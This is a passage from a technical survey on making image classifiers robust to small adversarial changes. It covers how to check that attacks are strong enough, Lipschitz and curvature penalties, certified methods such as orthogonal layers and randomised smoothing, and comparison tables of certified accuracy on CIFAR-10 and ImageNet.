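1. **Use stronger attacks, including some without gradients.** Add steps until the accuracy stops falling, then run a search that only compares outputs, such as Square Attack. If the search without gradients does more damage, the gradients were misleading.
2. **Transfer attacks from another network.** Altered images computed on a different network should do less harm than a direct attack. If they do more, the direct attack is missing something.
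3. **Restart from many random points.** In the example, a random start between −0.05 and 0.05 lands on the steep part 40% of the time, so ten starts would all miss it only 0.6% of the time.
4. **Let the allowed change grow.** With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with one of another class, so accuracy has to fall to zero. If it levels off earlier, the attack is faulty.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang covered all four. Besides the AutoAttack and transfer tests described earlier, they used five random restarts on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they raised the limit to 32/255, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

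The 2019 study by Woods and colleagues covered less. Their 450-step attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but they used no random restarts, and they state that they left out gradient-free attacks and transfer tests.

*Stochastic Lipschitz Constraints for Training Neural Networks That Resist Small Input Changes* argues that a gradient attack is sufficient because the method only changes the training penalty or makes gradients easier to follow. This argument is incomplete. The Half-Huber ReLU does make gradients easier to follow, but the penalty also flattens the network around the attack's starting point. The attack rescales every gradient to a fixed length, so small gradients don't slow it down, but a gradient that points in an unhelpful direction can still send it the wrong way.

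Their reason for skipping transfer tests is weaker. They reasoned that if it takes larger changes to make a network fail, smaller changes computed on another network cannot fool it. This assumes that the direct attack correctly measured the size of change needed, and a transfer test would check that assumption.

### Why random noise is a poor test

Adding random noise to the images and counting the errors is much easier than attacking a network, but it can miss almost every weakness. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain why in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. Suppose an image with n input elements lies at a distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and the tester draws a random change from a ball of radius δ. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

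½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, and random changes up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, this is about one in ten million. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so a change of length 10ε typically moves the image only about 10ε/√3,072, or 0.18ε, towards or away from the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. Small attacks fooled the typical network on 90% of test images. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. At least one change succeeded on 2.6% of these images when the changes were up to five times as long as the attack, and on 41% when they were up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, whose images have about 50 times as many input elements, attacks fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.2% of images, while random changes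 up to ten times as long fooled it on only 2.5%.

The CIFAR-10 rates are low, but far higher than the formula predicts. Real decision boundaries are curved, and the attack searched along only one gradient direction, so the true distance to the boundary was probably shorter than the distance the attack found. The formula therefore explains why noise is a weak test, but it can't predict how weak the test will be for a given network.

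The same paper shows that a function doesn't need steep slopes to be vulnerable. For example, suppose the inputs of two classes fill balls of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, with centres 0.1 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies more than 99.999% of inputs correctly, but nearly all of them lie within 0.1 of the boundary, so a change of that size can push them across it. This remains true even if the classifier's slope is arbitrarily small, because its margins are small too.

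### Adding noise during training

Of the ways to extend a penalty beyond the training images, adding noise to the images first requires the least extra computation, almost none. In the one-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts the input on the steep part in 42% of draws, and the penalty then flattens that part.

The benefit shrinks in high dimensions for the same reason that noise is a poor test. On CIFAR-10, noise of this size has a typical L2 length of 2.8, more than five times the usual attack limit of 0.5, but it moves the image by only about 0.05 in any given direction. A move of 0.5 in the attacker's direction would be ten standard deviations from the mean.

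Experiments support this. Noise of this size left Woods and colleagues' results nearly unchanged, and raising its standard deviation to 0.25 cut clean accuracy from 78.9% to 72.8%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang continued training their penalised transformer for ten epochs on images with noise of 4/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.66% to 52.04%. Sutton and colleagues, who trained without a slope penalty, found that even large noise didn't significantly reduce vulnerability to attacks, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. Light noise is worth adding because it has little downside, but it cannot replace adversarial training, which searches for the harmful directions.

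### Penalising curvature and departures from a straight line

Slopes at an image would say more about its surroundings if they couldn't change quickly. Let g be the length of the gradient at the image and H the fastest rate at which the gradient changes anywhere within a distance ε. The function can then change by at most

gε + ½Hε²

A slope penalty reduces the first term, and a curvature penalty reduces the second. The curvature term can easily be the larger one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang report an average ratio H/g of 2.15 for the loss of their penalised network, measured at the clean images, so the two terms are equal at a distance of 2/2.15, or 0.93. Changing every element of an ImageNet image by 4/255 moves it an L2 distance of 6.1, where the curvature term would be 6.5 times the slope term. This is a worst case, since an attack rarely follows the most curved direction all the way.

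Curvature at a single point has the same weakness as slope at a single point. In the example, both are zero at x = 0. Among the transformers, the adversarially trained network had nearly the same ratio at clean images, 2.17, and the penalised network was clearly more curved only away from the images. A more useful penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a finite distance away, and that distance should be close to the size of the expected attack. In the example, the gradient is unchanged after a shift of 0.005 but differs by 10 after a shift of 0.05.

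Another option is to penalise departures from local linearity. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang use a measure from Rocamora and colleagues, which draws two random changes η₁ and η₂ within the attack limit and a random weight α between 0 and 1. It then averages

|α · ℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − α) · ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂)|²

where ℓ is the loss. If the loss is a straight line between the two points, the result is zero. Using f from the example in place of ℓ, with shifts of 0 and 0.05 and α = ½, the mean of the two outputs is 0.2. The output at the midpoint is 0.15, so the squared error is 0.0025, and the measure detects the bend that the slope at zero misses.

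The average error was 0.00355 for the ordinary transformer, 0.0000186 for the one with the slope penalty and 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one. The slope penalty alone made the loss much closer to linear, but not as close as adversarial training did. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang only measured these quantities, so their results don't show how much robustness penalising them would add.

The curvature and linearity penalties also take more computation than the slope penalty. Comparing two gradients takes about four times as many large multiplications as ordinary training, as does measuring linearity with three extra loss values. The slope penalty on one random logit takes twice as many as ordinary training, and adversarial training with three attack steps takes three times as many. Short adversarial training is therefore a better use of computing time unless a curvature or linearity penalty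 gives clearly better results.

### Lipschitz training on sampled neighbours

Another approach measures how far the output moves between an image and a nearby point. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) use it in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* for classifiers that compare an image with typical examples, or prototypes. Their network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The classifier stores one prototype per class and chooses the class whose prototype has the embedding closest to the image's.

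Such a classifier has a safety radius. If the embedding lies 0.2 from the correct prototype and 0.6 from the nearest wrong one, it can move by half the difference between those distances, 0.2, before the decision can change, because moving the embedding reduces the difference by at most twice the length of the move. However, this radius applies to embeddings, and a small change to the image might move the embedding a long way. Khan and colleagues prove that if the network has a Lipschitz constant L around the image, the image's safe radius is the embedding's radius divided by L. With L = 0.5, the image's safe radius would be 0.4.

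To keep L small, they add random noise to each training image x to get a neighbour y, and penalise

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² · ‖x − y‖²)

where φ is the embedding and L is a limit chosen in advance. Every batch uses new neighbours. Only pairs that exceed the limit add to the loss. In the one-input example with L = 5, a neighbour at 0.05 may move the output by 0.25 but moves it by 0.4, so the penalty is 0.16 − 0.0625 = 0.0975. A neighbour at 0.015 moves the output by 0.05, which is within its limit of 0.075, and adds nothing.

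The method needs one extra forward pass and the matching backward pass, which is about as much computation as one random logit. It also avoids double backpropagation, so it doesn't depend on smooth activation functions.

Khan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They trained each network with and without the penalty, froze it, and compared three classifiers on top of it: an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary with a wide margin, and the prototypes. All results are averages over five splits of the training data.

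On MNIST, the network with both the penalty and prototypes kept 52.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.2, while every network without the penalty was close to zero. Results on the other datasets were much weaker. The table shows results for the prototype classifier, with the average L2 length of the smallest change the Carlini-Wagner attack found that flips the decision.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without penalty | Clean accuracy with penalty | Smallest change without penalty | Smallest change with penalty |
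|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and did not affect the smallest change, which was less than half the usual limit of 0.5. The gain on Imagenette is within one standard deviation. The figure for the unpenalised linear classifier moved from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs on that dataset, so the attack's results vary by more than the supposed gain.

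The choice of classifier often mattered more than the penalty. Without the penalty, prototypes resisted attacks better than the two linear classifiers. The theory treats prototypes and SVMs alike because both are trained for wide margins, but they gained different amounts from the penalty. Under PGD attacks on Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty was the most robust over most of the useful range.

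Khan and colleagues set the limit L to 0.032 and gave the penalty a weight λ of 10. They counted how many sampled pairs still broke the limit at the end of training, and measured the average stretch, which is the distance between two embeddings divided by the distance between their inputs.

| Dataset | λ | Pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
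| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

At the chosen weight, 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs broke the limit, so dividing the embedding's radius by 0.032 gives no guarantee. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their robustness results as purely empirical.

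The average stretch is also much smaller than the stretch in the steepest direction. In a linear approximation, the root-mean-square stretch in random directions is the Frobenius norm of the embedding's Jacobian divided by √n. An average of 0.081 on CIFAR-10 therefore implies a Frobenius norm of about 0.081 × 55.4 = 4.5 or more. The embedding has 64 dimensions, so the stretch in the steepest direction is at least 4.5/√64, or 0.56, which is 17 times the chosen limit. An attacker would look for that direction, and random neighbours almost never lie along it.

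The limit L had little influence. Setting it to 0, which penalises any movement of the embedding, gave almost the same loss curves as setting it to 0.032, and values of about 0.7 or more left the penalty inactive. At the chosen setting, the method is therefore close to an ordinary slope penalty measured over a finite distance. Woods and colleagues' dead zone, which also exempts gentle slopes, brought no clear benefit either.

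In early experiments with L = 1, Khan and colleagues accidentally included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. The penalty gave the attack a gradient unrelated to the classifier's decision, which made the networks look much more robust than they were. They warn others about this mistake because it hides a network's weaknesses even if the network's gradients are sound.

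In the April 2026 conference version, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, Khalid and Paaßen used L = 1 and a single-step attack, and reported that only the combination of penalty and prototypes consistently did better than the alternatives. The later paper doesn't say whether the mistake affected those results. But it found the penalty inactive at L = 1, so the reported advantage is unlikely to come from smoother embeddings.

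The later paper's results also need more checks. Khan and colleagues ran PGD from only one random start and left AutoAttack to future work. The advantage was largest under the single-step attack, smaller under PGD and, on CIFAR-10, absent under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Because the advantage shrank as the attacks got stronger, it may come partly from weak attacks, so a gradient-free attack would be the most informative next test.

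### Moving the pairs towards the steepest place

CLIP, Bungert and colleagues' method, avoids the problem of random directions by moving its pairs of points towards the steepest places. In the one-input example, the output changes 8 times as much as the input between 0 and 0.05. Moving the first point from 0 to 0.01 raises this ratio to 10, the true Lipschitz constant. CLIP penalises only the largest ratio, so averaging cannot hide steep places. A controller strengthens the penalty whenever training accuracy is above a chosen target and weakens it otherwise.

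Bungert and colleagues tested small networks against 100-step PGD with an L2 limit of 2. On MNIST, a target of 90% raised robust accuracy from 25.3% to 36.2% and clean accuracy from 89.8% to 91.6%, but a target of 95% did not improve robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the 90% target raised robust accuracy from 1.9% to 13.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.9%. Weight decay reached 6.0% robust accuracy at a similar clean accuracy. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best against the same attack during training.

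On Fashion-MNIST, CLIP lowered accuracy under random noise from 25.7% to 23.3% but raised accuracy under attack nearly sevenfold. Someone who tested only with noise would have concluded that CLIP made the network worse. The robust accuracies are still low, and nobody has shown that the method works on larger images. CLIP also searches from a limited set of pairs, so it can miss a steep place that none of them reaches.

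## Methods that prove a bound over the whole neighbourhood

A proof must cover every point in the neighbourhood, including those that a search such as CLIP's never evaluates. Two approaches do this at a useful scale for image classifiers. One builds the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and the other averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input. Both give each certified image a radius within which the decision cannot change, but with averaging this guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

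### Multiplying the bounds of the layers

The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is a bound for the whole network. A linear layer's bound is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU's is 1.

A network with two inputs shows why this product is usually far too large. The first layer doubles the first element and halves the second. After a ReLU, the second layer halves the first element and doubles the second. Both layers have a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the network doubles and halves each element once, so it never increases the distance between two inputs, and its true constant is 1. Multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Ten such pairs in a row would have a product of about a million, but their true constant would still be 1.

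Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*), so no known exact method stays fast as networks grow. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming to get closer than the product by considering all layers together. It applies to each neuron the fact that ReLU turns any change in its input into a change between 0 and 1 times as large. It then looks for one weight per neuron to combine these constraints into a bound for the whole network, subject to a large matrix having no positive eigenvalues. In the example, LipSDP finds the true constant of 1.

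*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls LipSDP's bounds the least conservative of any polynomial-time method, but notes severe problems with deep and wide networks. The matrix has a row for every neuron, and ul Abdeen and colleagues, who use a similar condition in training, say the computation grows with the cube of the number of activations. Ten times as many activations therefore take about 1,000 times as long. A single convolutional layer with 16 channels has 16,384 activations on a CIFAR-10 image, and a square matrix with that many rows has 268 million entries. Newer variants solve a small problem for each layer in turn. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), one of them has a running time that grows linearly with depth and a memory requirement that does not grow with depth.

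Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, offer a cheaper compromise. For two weight matrices W₀ and W₁ with a ReLU between them, their bound is

½ · ‖W₁W₀‖ + ½ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. In the example this gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5, between the true 1 and the product of 4. They prove that their bound improves on the product, and it scales to much larger networks than LipSDP does.

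These bounds can be computed after training, so they can supply the missing L for a network trained with the stochastic Lipschitz loss. They apply to the Half-Huber ReLU because its slope also stays between 0 and 1. But the loss reduces slopes only at the training images, while the bounds hold for all inputs, so the certified radii may still be tiny.

### Layers that cannot stretch

A more reliable approach is to choose layers for which the product is accurate. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. Then

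‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

so W changes the direction of its input but never the length. A chain of orthogonal layers also preserves length, and the product of their bounds, 1, is exact.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, sorts the methods by where the constraint acts. Some penalise the difference between WᵀW and the identity, but a penalty sets no strict limit on that difference. Others compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ is any square matrix. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on its diagonal and a number a and its negative elsewhere. Its exponential is a rotation by the angle a, so the matrix stays orthogonal however training changes a.

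Another method repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). If W scales some direction by 0.8, one step changes this factor to 0.944 and a second to 0.995. The factor approaches 1 quickly, but after a few steps the matrix is still only nearly orthogonal.

Activation functions can shorten vectors, which leaves some of the allowed stretch unused. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), reducing its length from 5 to 3, whereas taking absolute values gives (3, 4) and keeps the length at 5. Lipschitz networks therefore often use functions that sort pairs of values or take absolute values. However, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that networks with ReLU and skip connections can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

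Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used these ideas to train networks with up to two billion weights. Their optimiser keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every update, which takes at most five additional matrix multiplications. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, the network shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, some in each of four directions. They prove that if the image wraps around at its edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve every length are shifts, with or without a change of sign. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

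When the Lipschitz constant L is fixed at 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so training has to produce large margins. A radius of 0.141 requires a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. Hu and colleagues trained for a radius up to 1.5 times the one they would test, so they used separate ImageNet networks for small and large radii.

In a comparison by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for its image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

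Standard transformers cannot use this method. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the layers' slopes have no upper limit. Researchers have designed Lipschitz replacements for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The margin certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Programs also commonly estimate a spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the true norm from below. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of 32 layers, the product of the estimates is only 0.52 times the correct value, and every certified radius is 1.9 times too large.

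Such errors have produced false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable faults in the code of GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on a large share of the images.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that accounts for rounding in fully connected ReLU networks. Certified accuracy fell only slightly on four of the five tasks tested. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, though using measurements made before deployment recovered most of it. Anyone who relies on a Lipschitz certificate should at least compute an upper bound on each norm in high precision, even if training used low precision.

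### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the network's weights and layers alone. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

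can alter the majority decision. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain this with a Lipschitz bound. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, a smoothed probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, which is 2 here, however steep the original network is. The leading class's converted probability starts at 1.28, so an attacker has to move the image at least 1.28/2 = 0.64 to bring the class's probability down to one half.

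This works only if the network classifies very noisy images consistently. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, about 43 times the certified radius in the example. Developers therefore train the network on noisy images or place a denoiser in front of it. Smoothing can also provide a guarantee for a network trained with the stochastic Lipschitz loss, but that guarantee covers the majority vote, not the network's single prediction.

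The program cannot compute p_A exactly, so it estimates p_A from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If the network assigns 9,000 of 10,000 copies to the leading class, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.61. The sample size also limits the largest radius the method can certify. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, the radius at this noise level and confidence is at most 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.6 with 10,000.

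A certificate takes many more evaluations than a prediction, which needs roughly 100. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for this at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, an unlucky draw of noise may make up to one certificate in 1,000 false on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this unacceptable where security is critical. Drawing more samples can reduce the risk without shrinking the radius much, but it takes more computation.

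Raising the noise level σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The theorem requires σ to stay constant around the image, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice of σ and the radius for the classification. The two failure probabilities add up, and inference takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1 was between 15.6% and 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods with adjustable noise.

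Another way to save computation is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a simple test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They tune the test on unlabelled images so that, on average, the share of future images it approves even though an attacker has changed the prediction stays within a chosen limit.

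With that share set at 5%, 56.11% of ImageNet images passed their test at a radius of 0.14, while full smoothing certified 70.06%. Both results include predictions that were stable but wrong. The test took one evaluation instead of 1,950, plus 50 to determine the class. However, it guarantees nothing about any particular image, so it gives no assurance against an attacker who can choose which image to alter.

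### Smoothing only part of the network

*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) combines a Lipschitz bound with smoothing. It splits the network into two parts. The first part turns the image into a list of intermediate values. The method adds noise to these values instead of the image, runs only the second part on each noisy copy, and takes a vote among the outputs.

Smoothing gives a radius R for the intermediate values. To convert it into a radius for the image, the program needs to know how far the first part can stretch a change. Let L(γ) be an upper bound on the first part's local Lipschitz constant within a distance γ of the image. The certified radius is then the largest value, over all γ, of

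min(R / L(γ), γ)

Suppose R is 0.64 and L is 0.8 within a distance of 1. An image change of 0.8 then moves the intermediate values by at most 0.64, so the certified radius is 0.8. If the program had computed L only within a distance of 0.5, the certified radius would be 0.5. Zhong and Tandon search for the best γ by repeatedly halving the range, or use a quicker approximation.

The method improves on ordinary smoothing when L is below 1, so training penalises L. Unlike the stochastic Lipschitz loss, this penalty acts on a proven upper bound for a region around the image. Zhong and Tandon found that splitting the network after the first layer was enough, and such a bound is easy to compute there. They also observed that later layers often stretch distances more. Smoothing suits those layers because it needs no Lipschitz bound for them.

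On CIFAR-10, SPLITZ reached a certified accuracy of 63.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 43.2% at a radius of 1. The best earlier smoothing method in the comparison reached 60.2% and 39.8%, and ordinary smoothing reached 43.0% and 22.0%. The paper claims a consistent improvement, but on ImageNet the earlier method did better at a radius of 1.5, with 39.8% against 38.6%, and SPLITZ led by less than one percentage point at radii of 2 and 3.

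### Bounding how often a slope limit fails

In 2020, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed a guarantee about a whole distribution of inputs. They argue that a low global Lipschitz constant is more than most trained networks can satisfy, so they allow exceptions. Draw two inputs x and x′ at random from the distribution. A network is probabilistically Lipschitz if

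Pr( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε

for a chosen slope limit k, distance r and failure rate ε. With ε at zero and no limit on r, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

The proof needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which comes from a generative model, a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs such as images of digits. The PROLIP algorithm takes a box in the space of random numbers, finds a region that contains every input the model can produce from that box, and computes an upper bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant in that region. If the bound is below k, the box's probability is added to the proven total. For example, three boxes might have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15% and bounds of 3, 4 and 9. If k is 5, the first two count, and the total is 80%. Cutting the third box into smaller ones might give tighter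 bounds, so that part of its 15% also counts.

This guarantee gives little protection against an attacker, because both x and x′ come from the distribution of normal inputs. An attacker deliberately chooses an image that the generative model might almost never produce. The guarantee also applies to the model's images, which may differ from real ones. It is better suited to showing that a network behaves steadily in ordinary use.

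### Comparing the guarantees and their costs

| Method | Where the randomness enters | What it guarantees | Training cost | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Lipschitz loss | choice of logits at each training step | nothing | about twice ordinary training | one evaluation |
| Lipschitz layers | nowhere | no change within the radius alters the decision | slightly above ordinary for LipNeXt, more for many older designs | one evaluation, including the certificate |
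| Randomised smoothing | noise added to copies of the input | the same, with a stated probability | about that of ordinary training, on noisy images | about 100 evaluations, and thousands more for a certificate |
| SPLITZ | noise added after the first part of the network | the same, with a stated probability | ordinary training plus a local bound for each image | as for smoothing, plus the local bound |
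| Probabilistic Lipschitz analysis | draws from a model of the inputs | most pairs of nearby normal inputs respect the slope limit | a generative model, then an analysis of many boxes | one evaluation |

A system needs Lipschitz layers if it has to answer in real time or if its certificates must not fail by chance. The developer has to train the network with these layers from the start. Smoothing is the better choice for a large existing model, especially a transformer, if there is time to run the model thousands of times for each decision.

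### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table lists results for L2 changes. The ordinary smoothing result is the baseline that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured with 2,000 evaluations per image. The 2024 SPLITZ results show how smoothing performs at larger radii.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Method | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 81.7% | LipNeXt | 2026 |
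| CIFAR-10 | 0.282 | 68.6% | LipNeXt | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 55.8% | LipNeXt | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 63.2% | SPLITZ | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | SPLITZ | 2024 |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 56.1% | Randomised smoothing | 2026 |
| ImageNet | 0.141 | 41.2% | LipNeXt | 2026 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | LipNeXt | 2026 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 38.6% | SPLITZ | 2024 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 23.9% | SPLITZ | 2024 |

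Smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz layers wherever the two can be compared. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so SPLITZ's result of 63.2% on CIFAR-10 from a larger radius means it certifies at least that share at a radius of 0.424, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, SPLITZ certifies at least 38.6% of images and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Lipschitz layers have the advantage of giving a deterministic certificate from a single evaluation.

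Lipschitz networks have improved, but more of the improvement comes from data and size than is apparent from the headline figures. The CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt come from a network with 512 million weights, trained with additional artificial images. BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025 with 68 million weights, was also trained with artificial images and reached 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the same three radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.141, BRONet certified 40.7% with 86 million weights and artificial images, half a point less than LipNeXt with two billion weights and no artificial images. LipNeXt made its clearest advance at a radius of 1, where the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%.

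Certified accuracy can be close to accuracy under attack when the attack size is the same. At an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, SPLITZ certifies 63.2%, about three points below the best straight-line estimate of accuracy under attack for the 2019 networks of Woods and colleagues, which was 66%. The networks differ, and the 66% is a rough estimate from a single attack, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

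The gap is much wider for L∞ attacks, which these methods were not designed for. An L2 certificate covers an L∞ limit only if its radius is at least as large as the largest L2 change the limit allows. That change is 1.74 for the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, which exceeds the radius of every CIFAR-10 result in the table, and 1.52 for a limit of 1/255 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, SPLITZ certifies 31.2% at a radius of 2, while the adversarially trained transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang kept 72.46% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Part of this 41-point gap exists because the L2 certificate also has to cover large changes to a few pixels, which an L∞ attacker cannot make.
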